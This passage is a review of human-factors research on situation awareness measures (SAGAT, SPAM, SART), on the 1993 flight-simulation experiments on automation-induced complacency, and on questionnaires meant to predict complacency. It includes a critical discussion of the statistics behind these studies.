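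If they are right, a clearer display will solve only part of the problem, and designers should also leave some decisions to people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper on a simulated control task, explored intermediate levels of automation for this reason. Researchers have since pooled many such experiments. The link between awareness and speed is only a correlation, though. People who had left the decisions to the expert system also had less practice at making them, which could have slowed them down even if they fully understood the situation.

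### Whether the freezes spoil the measurement

Stopping a task to ask questions may change how people do it. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who had flown 2,803 hours on average. Each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemies. In five missions, the pilots knew the simulation would not stop. In the other ten, they knew it might, and in half of those it did, for two minutes. Neither the stops nor knowing that one might happen had a statistically significant effect on how many enemies the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down themselves. The pilots said they had not prepared for the questions.

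The number of kills was almost identical in all three conditions, which is reassuring, but the losses are less clear because pilots died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did not happen. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as if 90 different people had flown them. Any consistent differences in skill among the six pilots would therefore have added noise and made a real effect harder to detect. However, Moens and colleagues report that in later work Endsley found 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload from SAGAT, and none found any.

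These tests can't rule out that the questions change awareness itself. An operator who has just answered a question about the cooling valve may check it as soon as the screens come back. Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised this objection in 1995, arguing that the questions cue operators to what is important. Drawing questions at random from the whole job spreads the cues but doesn't remove them, and Moens and colleagues consider the matter unresolved.

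Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory, since people answer in front of blank screens. Endsley replied that people could still answer five or six minutes into a freeze with no sign of forgetting. Her later review found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. These findings answer the concern about forgetting during the freeze fairly well, but they don't show that people store everything they are aware of as they work.

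The gap between what people remember and what they can quickly look up matters most for experts. An experienced air traffic controller may not remember an aircraft's height because it is always on the screen and takes half a second to find. The controller would get the SAGAT question wrong but still handle the traffic well. Parts of Endsley's method weaken this objection. Answers only have to be approximately right, participants may guess from experience, and many questions are about meaning or the future, which nobody can read off a screen. The objection still seems valid for Level 1 questions about exact readings.

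SAGAT is also limited in practice because nobody can freeze a real aircraft or reactor. Endsley thought researchers might be able to question one pilot while another flew, but only with extreme caution. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded brain activity while people performed a complex task and monitored automation, to see whether these recordings could replace the freezes.

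### Timing the answers instead

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, leaves the task running and the displays visible. A telephone rings at the controller's desk, and when the controller picks it up, the researcher asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the phone measures workload, and the time taken to give a correct answer measures awareness.

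A controller who remembers the heights might answer in one second, one who knows where to look in two, and one who has lost track of the traffic in eight. SAGAT would score the last two as equally wrong, whereas SPAM would score the second higher for knowing where to look.

However, a slow answer may mean that the controller was busy, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. Controllers can also delay answering the phone until things are quieter, so the questions tend to miss the moments when awareness is most at risk. Answering questions while working can also interfere with the work. According to Moens and colleagues, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload.

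Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the methods' sensitivity, meaning the share of studies in which a method detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between two displays. Sensitivity was 94 percent for SAGAT, 73 percent for real-time probes (questions that people answer as they work) and 64 percent for SPAM. The SAGAT figure covers the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. Across all 152 studies that used SAGAT in some form, sensitivity was 85.5 percent.

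SAGAT's advantage is probably real, but these percentages make the methods look better than they are. A study that made several comparisons counted as a success if at least one came out as expected, so a method could fail most of its comparisons and still score 100%. Endsley, who did the analysis, also invented SAGAT, though the studies she analyzed are by many researchers. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best-supported method, but note that all the evidence they found for its validity came from Endsley's own reviews.

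### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Endsley's review also reported that awareness scores predicted task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that much of this reported relationship came from how the review selected results. The review counted a paper as full support if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, and it averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

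A typical paper in the review had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test in a study of that size has about a 41 percent chance of being significant. The chance that none of the three is significant is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or about 21 percent, so the paper has a 79 percent chance of at least one significant result, which is enough for full marks. With more tests, full marks become almost certain.

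Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 correlations in them. The average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results, and 92 percent of the correlations were below 0.46. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers omitted 139 results or described them only as not significant.

Endsley justified the filtering by rightly pointing out that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing a reactor's temperature, for example, doesn't help an operator type a report faster. But a researcher has to decide what is relevant before seeing the results, and Endsley's review in effect treated a correlation as relevant if it was statistically significant.

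Bakdash and co-authors (2021) conducted a larger meta-analysis of 678 correlations between awareness and performance, taken from 77 papers and covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in awareness scores accounted for about 7 percent of the differences in performance. The plausible range for an individual correlation was −0.15 to 0.60. The researchers concluded that a design which improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories of awareness may need revision.

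A weak average link between awareness and performance is not surprising for people who supervise automation. While the machine works, the results are good whether or not the supervisor knows what is happening. Awareness should matter mainly when the machine fails, which is when Endsley and Kiris found slower decisions. A good SAGAT score is therefore not enough to show that a display will help in an emergency. The designer has to stage the emergency and measure what people do.

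### Ratings of one's own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is much easier to use than SAGAT or SPAM. After the task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three ratings concern the demand on their attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention: how alert they were, how much they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The other three concern understanding: how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation was. The researcher adds up the ratings in each group and calculates:

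SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand and understanding each range from 3 to 21 and supply from 4 to 28, so the score can be anything from −14 to 46. The scoring is based on the idea that people lose awareness when a situation demands more attention than they can give it.

Suppose an operator on a quiet shift has an understanding score of 15, a demand score of 6 and a supply score of 16. The awareness score is 15 − (6 − 16) = 25. On a busy shift, demand rises to 18 and the other two stay the same, so the awareness score is 15 − (18 − 16) = 13. The higher workload has almost halved the awareness score, although the operator reports understanding the situation just as well. Workload also affects the score through the rating of spare mental capacity, which is part of supply.

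High workload can reduce awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. But researchers can't use SART to test whether this happens, because its formula builds in part of the relationship between workload and awareness. Salmon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which SART scores were closely related to NASA Task Load Index scores.

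SART scores are also only weakly related to what people know. Salmon and colleagues used SART, questions during freezes and interviews on the same military planning task, and found no significant correlation between any two of the three. Only the answers during freezes were significantly correlated with performance. An earlier study of fighter pilots also found no correlation between SART and SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report that in Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and people's answers to factual questions, though a few found moderate correlations.

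According to Endsley, people who rate their own awareness are really reporting their confidence and workload. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people answered factual questions and said how sure they were of each answer. Those with higher SART scores were more confident but got fewer answers right. People may also judge their awareness by how things turned out, and rate it highly after a success that was mostly luck. In the 2008 study of feedback from cars, drivers' ratings did not change when their actual awareness did.

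A supervisor's confidence in their own awareness is still worth measuring, although it is not a measure of awareness itself. An operator who knows they have lost track of a process can check the display again or ask a colleague, but one who feels fully aware has no reason to do either and may keep relying on an out-of-date understanding of the process until the automation fails.

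## The 1993 flight-simulation experiment on complacency

In the best-known experiment on complacency, from 1993, researchers staged failures of an automated system in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, and many participants missed most of them. A similar experiment on air traffic control in 1989 had found almost no complacency, and the difference between the two results suggests when complacency occurs.

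### An air traffic control aid that failed twice

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with its height and speed printed beside it. The students had to spot any two aircraft on the same path at the same height, which meant constantly comparing numbers across the screen. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out these pairs. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of their task.

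The aid missed two pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the students to depend on the aid more and more, and so to do worse on these pairs than students without it. But the 20 students with the aid caught 35 of 40 (two pairs for each student), and the 20 without it caught 36 of 40. The aid seemed to slow students down at first. They took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the first missed pair, against 14.1 seconds without the aid. For the second pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

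The gap closed because the students without the aid had slowed down by almost ten seconds, probably from fatigue. The students with the aid were hardly faster at the end than at the beginning, so the result doesn't show that complacency wore off. The times also varied so much between people that the last comparison can't rule out a delay of ten seconds or more.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, thought the students had escaped complacency because the session was fairly short and monitoring was their only task. The first reason is weak, since their own participants also worked for two hours in total and became complacent after about 20 minutes. The second is more convincing, because a pilot has to fly the aircraft, talk on the radio and manage the fuel while the automation runs, whereas the students had only a radar screen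 to watch.

### Three tasks on one screen

To test this, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts simplified versions of several cockpit tasks on one screen. People did three of them at the same time:

- **Tracking.** A circle drifts around a window, and the person uses a joystick to keep it in the centre.
- **Fuel management.** Two main tanks constantly lose fuel, and the person switches pumps on and off to keep both near a target level.
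- **System monitoring.** Four gauges show temperatures and pressures. Their pointers always waver a little around the middle, and a malfunction shifts one of them away from it.

Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten minutes. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant didn't respond in time, the program reset the gauge without any notice of the missed fault.

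The main measure of complacency was the share of these automation failures that people caught. The researchers also timed the responses.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described the main experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). It had 24 participants, aged 19 to 43. For some, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 percent) or 9 of 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the levels as 88 and 52 percent, but the 52 appears to be a mistake.

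Everyone first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes and was told to give them equal attention. The researchers then said that the gauges would be automated and that people should focus on tracking and fuel. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable, so people had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a total failure.

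### How many failures people caught

The difference between constant and variable reliability was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. On average, people caught 82 percent of the failures when reliability varied and 33 percent when it was constant. They could read the gauges well enough to catch over 75 percent of the malfunctions when they did all the tasks by hand, according to a later account by Parasuraman's group in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of Navy-funded papers.

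The practical result depends on what the person and the machine catch together, which the table estimates from the average detection rates. It uses 33 percent for both levels of constant reliability because the two groups did not differ significantly.

| Automation | Failures left to the person in ten minutes | Share of those the person caught | Share of all malfunctions caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
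| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 2 | 33% | 92% |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 7 | 33% | 71% |
| Alternating between the two | 2 or 7 | 82% | 95% |
| None | 16 | 75% | 75% |

With the less reliable constant automation, person and machine together did slightly worse than a person alone. The alternating automation caught only 72 percent of malfunctions by itself, but person and machine together did better with it than with automation that consistently caught 87.5 percent. After the automation failed completely, the people who had worked with constant automation improved, but they did not reach the other group's level in the remaining 20 minutes.

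The variable group probably did not do better than the people with 87.5 percent automation just because it had more failures to find. People usually detect more signals when signals are common, but the people with 56.25 percent automation had seven failures in every block and still missed most of them. This evidence is limited, because with perhaps six people at each constant level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two levels.

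Response times were about the same in all conditions. A simple model shows how this could happen even if some people paid much less attention to the gauges. Suppose a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises a shifted pointer immediately. Someone who looks every 30 seconds will catch a third of the malfunctions that last ten seconds, and someone who looks every 12 seconds will catch about 83 percent. Both will take five seconds on average to notice the malfunctions they catch. With such a short time limit, a person who looks rarely will miss failures but won't be slow to respond to the ones they see.

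### Attention went to the other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran a second experiment in which people had only the gauges to watch. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, which leaves 16 for this one. Detection was nearly perfect whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

The problem of missed failures disappeared in the second experiment, although watching four gauges is duller than flying a simulated aircraft. If boredom or drowsiness had caused the problem, it should have got worse. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore describe complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people attend more to the tasks that will go wrong without them and less to the one that mostly runs on its own.

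If the people with constant automation had moved attention from the gauges to the other tasks, they should have done better at those tasks, but there was no significant difference in tracking or fuel management. Perhaps the extra attention was of little use, since a person who is already keeping the circle near the centre may not do much better by watching it more closely. The measure of fuel management was also imprecise. In another experiment in the same 1992 report, scores on it varied so much between people that an apparent benefit of automation was not statistically significant. The detection rates measure only how often people missed what the gauges showed, not where they were looking, so researchers later recorded eye movements.

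Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". When people meet something new and it keeps behaving in the same way, they form an impression of it early and stop reconsidering it. Automation that is noticeably worse for ten minutes out of every twenty gives them a reason to keep reconsidering. The result fits this idea, but the researchers did not measure what people believed about the automation during the task.

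The instructions are another possible cause. Thackray and Touchstone told their students that backing up the computer was an important part of the task, whereas Parasuraman's participants were told to concentrate on something else. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, tested 30 people on the same three tasks and told them to focus on all three equally. Most were student or qualified private pilots with little flying experience. The group still did worse when the automation's reliability was constant, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

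The effect was probably smaller, though. Prinzel's score averages the detection rate with the rate of avoiding false alarms, and it was 0.77 with constant reliability and 0.86 with variable reliability. If there were no false alarms, these scores would correspond to detection rates of about 54 and 71 percent, a gap of 17 points compared with 49 in 1993. The gap also came entirely from people who had little confidence in their ability to monitor. Prinzel changed other things too, such as letting people hand over the tracking task to automation, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the instructions.

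### Screen position, expertise and practice

In the 1993 experiment, the gauges were away from the centre of the screen, so people might have missed the failures only because they were looking at the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. According to Prinzel, people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5 percent, and again did better when it varied. Making a display more prominent is therefore not enough to make people check it.

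Experience helps somewhat. The Navy collection compares 12 non-pilots with eight experienced pilots. The non-pilots' detection rate fell from over 75 percent by hand to about 32 percent with automation, while the pilots' rate fell from about 70 to 55 percent. Parasuraman's group stressed that both groups got worse, though the pilots' decline was only about a third as large. The pilots were no better at detecting malfunctions by hand, so they seem to have done better with automation because they kept checking. With only eight pilots, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

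The simulation is much simpler than a cockpit, which might make pilots take it less seriously. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes another experiment in which pilots of small aircraft used a type of automation found in real cockpits that displays engine readings and alerts the crew to problems. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with this system than when they monitored the engines themselves.

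Longer training with the automation does not seem to solve the problem. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training, at one of three levels of reliability. High constant reliability increased complacency, and participants also felt that their mental workload had fallen by the end. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency. Practice with a machine that usually works gives people more evidence that it usually works, so it may make them more complacent.

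Doing the automated task by hand from time to time works better. In one experiment in the Navy collection, 18 non-pilots in three groups worked with automated gauges. After 40 minutes, all three groups were catching only about 35 percent of the automation's failures. One group then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. A second group did this only if its detection rate had been too low, and the third continued with automation throughout. When the automation came back, the first two groups caught about 62 percent of its failures, considerably more than the third.

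The benefit faded with time, but a second period of manual work restored it in a further experiment. Pilots also benefited. The ten minutes of manual work may have given people a fresh sense of how often malfunctions happen, or just reminded them that the gauges existed. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of both the decline and the recovery. It notes that researchers knew when these effects occurred but had no strong psychological theory of them.

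### When the automation fails only once

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed twice every ten minutes, a rate no airline would accept, so in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman studied automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. According to the 2010 review, people who also had manual tasks often missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late in the session than if it came early. Complacency therefore doesn't depend on people getting used to frequent failures.

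The stakes appeared higher in a 1999 driving-simulator experiment. People rode in a car controlled by an automated highway system until an emergency required them to take over, and only half did. While the automation was driving, participants felt less active, made less mental effort and showed lower physiological activation. The failure to take over is classed as complacency in the 2010 review, and it may well be. But the number of people who took over doesn't show whether the others weren't watching the road or saw the danger and waited for the car to brake, which are different mistakes. The experiment's recommendations included making it clear to drivers what the automation is doing.

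Some researchers believe that people handle the first failure worst because they have never seen the machine fail, and that afterwards they trust it less and check it more. Thackray and Touchstone's results appear to fit this view, since the aid slowed people down significantly only on the first missed pair. The 1993 results don't fit it, because people with the constant automation kept missing most of its failures, even though it failed 20 times for some of them and 70 times for others over the 100 minutes before the total failure. Parasuraman and Manzey report that some later experiments found a first-failure effect and others did not.

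Part of the disagreement may come from whether people find out that they missed a failure, since a first failure can only make them more careful if they know about it. In the flight simulation, the green light stayed on and the gauge soon went back to normal, so someone who missed a failure had no way of knowing that it had happened. A driver whose automated car runs into the vehicle in front will realize that the automation failed.

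### When an unreliable aid stops helping

Lowering the automation's reliability might reduce complacency somewhat, since the 2010 review cites evidence that people catch a larger share of failures when failures are more common. However, people remain complacent at surprisingly low levels of reliability, and less reliable automation does less of the work.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments in 2007 and estimated that people tended to do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one when its reliability was below roughly 70 percent. The 1993 figures imply a similar threshold. If a person catches 75 percent of malfunctions alone but only 33 percent of those the automation misses, the automation has to catch about 63 percent before the two together do as well as the person alone.

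Neither the 63 percent nor Wickens and Dixon's 70 percent is a safe minimum reliability for a real system. The 63 percent would fall to zero if people checked automated gauges as carefully as manual ones, and would rise if they checked them less than they did in 1993. It also leaves out false alarms, which take time to investigate. The 70 percent is an average over different tasks, and an aid that is right 90 percent of the time may still be useless if it fails when people most need help.

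### From two failures in ten minutes to one in six months

The 1993 experiment shows convincingly that people busy with other tasks can miss most of an automated system's failures, even though they can easily see the same malfunctions when they look for them. It is much less informative about how often this happens at work. A supervisor who works 40 hours a week and sees one failure in six months has about 1,000 hours between failures. The more reliable automation in the experiment failed 12 times an hour, which is roughly 12,000 times as often. Even one failure per half-hour session is about 2,000 times as often.

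Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99 to 100 percent reliable. There is good reason to expect this, because Singh, Tiwari and Singh found more complacency at higher reliability, and someone who has seen a machine work for months has stronger grounds for ignoring it than someone who has used it for half an hour. But the experiments don't show how much worse people would get. The detection rate might fall from 33 percent to almost nothing, or it might level off because people still glance at the display out of habit.

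Real work also has safeguards that the simulation left out. A second pilot may notice what the first one misses, and many faults last longer than ten seconds or set off a separate alarm. People may also check more carefully when lives depend on it than they did in the simulation, where missing a failure had no consequences.

Rare failures are difficult to test directly. If each person sees only one failure, the experiment records only whether they caught it, so it needs many more people. It would need about 80 people per design to have a good chance of showing that one design raises detection from 60 to 80 percent. Thackray and Touchstone had already suggested long field studies in which researchers introduce occasional failures into real or highly realistic work.

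The follow-ups closest to the 1993 design are from the 1990s and 2000s, and newer work also looks at automation that gets worse without failing outright. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid whose reliability dropped without warning. It estimates how large the drop had to be for a person to have a 50 percent chance of reporting a failure within a given time. Noticing a drop in reliability is a different skill from catching individual errors. Someone may realise that an aid has become unreliable after missing several of its mistakes, or catch one mistake and put it down to bad luck.

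Calling the 1993 participants complacent is also questionable, because the term implies a standard for how often people should look at the gauges, and the experiment had none. The researchers had told them to focus on tracking and fuel. With the more reliable automation, a person who looked every 30 seconds would miss fewer than two malfunctions in ten minutes, each of which corrected itself. Looking often enough to catch them all would have taken attention away from tracking and fuel. The experiment gave participants no way to judge whether that was worth it, because they didn't know how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a drifting circle or a low fuel tank.

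## Questionnaires that measure a person's tendency to complacency

A questionnaire takes a few minutes, whereas counting missed failures takes hours in a simulator, and many participants when failures are as rare as in real work. If attitudes to automation predicted who would stop checking it, employers could identify in advance who needed extra training. The best-known questionnaire for this purpose dates from 1993, and another team published a revision in 2019.

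### Attitudes and behaviour

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, distinguished complacent behaviour from complacency potential, which means attitudes such as overconfidence in machines. In their view, these attitudes may lead to complacent behaviour only when combined with another condition, such as heavy workload, fatigue, unfamiliar equipment or poor communication in the crew.

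In one incident report, a crew had to descend to 24,000 feet by a certain point. The flight computer held this restriction until the captain entered a new cruising speed, which erased it. The two pilots were looking at different pages of the computer's display and noticed too late, so the aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence in the computer. The crew had probably been just as confident on earlier flights, when nothing erased a restriction.

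### The Complacency Potential Rating Scale

Singh and colleagues wrote 100 statements about automation, and four readers who knew the incident reports picked 20 of the statements. Four of the 20 are fillers that help show whether people are answering carefully. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher reverses the ratings for statements critical of automation. Totals for the 16 scored statements run from 16 to 80. The first 139 people to complete the scale, all students, averaged 57.7.

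The statements are about everyday technology of the time, such as cash machines, cruise control, video recorders and medical scanners. The paper lists 12 of them in full, and none is about how often a person checks a machine. Someone who agrees that automatic landing systems have made flying safer gets a higher score, even though the statement may be true.

Singh and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. It produced one group about automation in general and four that they named confidence, reliance, trust and safety. They also reported high internal consistency, which means that people who agree with one statement in a group tend to agree with the others. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the statements from the four named groups to 475 people and found much lower consistency:

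| Group | Example, paraphrased | Number of statements | Consistency in 1993 | Consistency in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Medical scanners give very reliable diagnoses | 4 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Cash machines protect accounts from dishonest people | 3 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Trust | Computers have made bank transfers safer | 3 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Safety | Depositing money in a machine feels safer than giving it to a cashier | 2 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

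A consistency of 1 would be perfect, and Singh and colleagues considered 0.7 adequate for a new scale. Some of the technology had gone out of use by 2019, which may explain part of the drop. The 1993 figures also conflict with each other. The strongest factor accounted for only 19.1 percent of the variation in people's answers, which limits the consistency of the whole 16-statement scale to about 0.72, yet the paper reports 0.90. The 2019 figure for the 12 statements together was 0.74, so the scale is probably a rough measure of how favourably people see automation rather than four precise measures of different attitudes.

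The scores do seem to be stable. When 44 of the students completed the scale again three months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. (The paper's abstract swaps this figure with the 0.90.)

### Whether the scores predict missed failures

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) describes an early test of the scale. Twenty-four non-pilots did the three flight-simulation tasks from the 1993 complacency experiment, with the gauges automated. The researchers split the sample at the median complacency score. Only in the high-scoring half, people with higher scores tended to detect fewer of the automation's failures (a correlation of −0.42 between score and detection rate).

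An even split leaves 12 people in each half, too few for a correlation of −0.42 to be statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.20, so the true relationship could be strong, absent, or weak in the opposite direction. The researchers would have needed about 42 people in that half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of this size.

Splitting the sample causes further problems. Researchers who test everyone together and then each half separately have three chances to find a correlation. A correlation in one half also doesn't show that the halves differ. Even if the correlation among the low scorers had been zero, the two halves' correlations would have differed by less than one standard error. The dividing line also depends on who takes part, so a person who scores 58 may be a high scorer in one study and a low scorer in the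 next.

Two other questionnaires in the experiment measured extraversion and how energetic people felt. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who felt energetic caught more failures at first than those who did not.

### Boredom, absent-mindedness and self-confidence

Other researchers looked for personality traits that go with complacency. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a NASA study in which 40 people did the same kind of flight-simulation tasks. They also completed the complacency scale and two other questionnaires, one on how easily they get bored and one on absent-mindedness, with questions such as how often they fail to notice signposts.

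People with high complacency scores monitored worse than everyone else when the automation's reliability was constant. They were also more prone to boredom and rated their workload higher (57.1 on the NASA Task Load Index, compared with 46.7 for low scorers).

Later reviews disagree about the study's finding on boredom. Prinzel, who led the study, writes that proneness to boredom correlated with both complacency potential and task performance, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes the finding differently. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review from the US research organisation MITRE, gives correlations with complacency potential of 0.60 for boredom and 0.71 for absent-mindedness. These are correlations between questionnaires, not with missed failures. DeVries (2001), in the master's thesis *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*,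 also concluded that personality influences complacency, but the thesis appears to describe the same study, so it is not independent support.

The correlations are surprisingly high for questionnaires with such different content, since liking cash machines has no obvious connection to being forgetful. If the figures are right, the three traits overlap so much that a study of 40 people is too small to show which of them matters for monitoring.

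The high scorers also had almost twice the tracking error of the low scorers (30.2 against 16.0), so they were not simply neglecting the gauges to concentrate on the manual tasks. They may have had trouble doing several things at once, or made less effort, but neither would explain why their monitoring was worse only when reliability was constant.

Prinzel also disputes the argument that boredom does not cause complacency. That argument is based on the 1993 finding that people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. Prinzel reasonably objects that the researchers had no data on whether those people were bored.

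Prinzel's other experiment suggests that self-efficacy, or people's confidence in their ability to do a task, protects against complacency but can hurt performance when tasks get harder. Only the less confident half of the participants became complacent, although both halves had monitored equally well in an earlier test. When the tasks got harder, 87 percent of the less confident people handed the tracking over to the computer, and Prinzel reports that none of the confident people did. The confident group then performed worse and rated their workload higher. An employer who chose confident supervisors to avoid complacency might get people who refuse help when they are overloaded.

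### The 2019 revision

By 2019, researchers described complacency as a shift of attention away from automation and towards other tasks. The 1993 statements hardly mention this shift, so Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new ones that don't name any particular technology. Many describe someone who is busy, because the team expected almost everyone to say they would monitor the automation if they had nothing else to do.

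They recruited 500 online workers, paid them 50 cents each, and removed 25 whose answers looked careless or very unusual. The remaining 475 people's answers to the old scale fitted neither the four groups from 1993 nor a single overall attitude. The ten new statements fell into two groups of five. The alleviating workload subscale covers attitudes to using automation, such as whether it makes sense to delegate tasks to it when busy. The monitoring subscale covers attitudes to checking it, such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. A high score on the monitoring subscale means that a person is less willing to monitor, though one passage in the paper states the reverse.

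The two subscales correlated at 0.14, so people who are keen to use automation are only slightly more likely than others to think they needn't check it. Merritt and colleagues recommend treating the subscales as separate questionnaires.

Participants imagined being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet, and said how often they would monitor the automation, from never to constantly. The table shows how these answers correlated with scores on each questionnaire, including one on general trust in machines and one on whether people expect automation to perform almost perfectly.

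| Questionnaire | Correlation with stated monitoring | Correlation with general trust in machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 complacency scale (12 statements) | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Alleviating workload | −0.07 | 0.56 |
| Monitoring | −0.38 | 0.16 |
| General trust in machines | −0.15 | – |
| High expectations of automation | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The −0.42 given for the monitoring subscale in the paper's abstract is a regression coefficient, not a simple correlation. Adding the two new subscales to all the older questionnaires explained another 10 percent of the variation in stated monitoring, essentially because of the monitoring subscale.

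This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subscale and the outcome measure nearly the same thing. One subscale statement concerns how likely the person is to watch automation carefully for errors when busy, and the outcome is how carefully the person expects to watch it in five cases. Someone who wants to appear conscientious will give matching answers to both. Most of the respondents also knew automation from low-risk products such as car navigation, and few can have known how they would behave in a jet cockpit. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the subscale against eye movements or delays in noticing failures, and with professionals in safety-critical jobs.

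Researchers have compared the 1993 scale with people's actual detection of failures, but only in small samples, and its statements have little to do with monitoring.

### Trust questionnaires as an alternative

Researchers can also ask people how much they trust the system they are using. These ratings can change as people gain experience. Trust often drops after a failure and recovers if no more failures follow. A complacency scale is instead supposed to measure a lasting tendency that applies to many machines, although Merritt and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether a person's tendency is similar across technologies.

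*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In both, people trusted more reliable automation more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were harder to monitor. However, according to the 2010 review, trust ratings and monitoring were directly related only when the researchers pooled the data from both experiments.

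Pooling two experiments gives a larger sample, which can reveal a real relationship too weak to detect in either one. It can also create a correlation that exists in neither. Suppose people in one experiment gave an average trust rating of 60 and caught 70 percent of failures, while people in the other gave an average rating of 80 and caught 50 percent because their displays were harder to read. Even if trust was unrelated to catching failures within each experiment, the pooled data would show that people with more trust caught fewer failures.

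Differences in reliability can have the same effect. If high reliability makes people trust a system more and gives them less reason to check it, trust and monitoring will move in opposite directions even if neither affects the other. A better test would compare people who used equally reliable automation in the same experiment.

The relationship is also likely to be loose because, as Singh and colleagues pointed out, pilots under heavy workload may rely on automation they don't trust much when they have no time to do anything else. A trust questionnaire and the 1993 scale would both miss this kind of complacency. The 2019 monitoring subscale might detect some of it, because one of its five statements is about watching automation carefully when busy.

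### What a score can be used for

Complacency scores are most useful in research on groups. An experimenter can use them to check that two groups had similar attitudes before one of them tried a new display, or to see whether a training course changed what people think about checking automation. For a study of monitoring, the 2019 monitoring subscale is the better choice, as long as the researcher also measures people's behavior.

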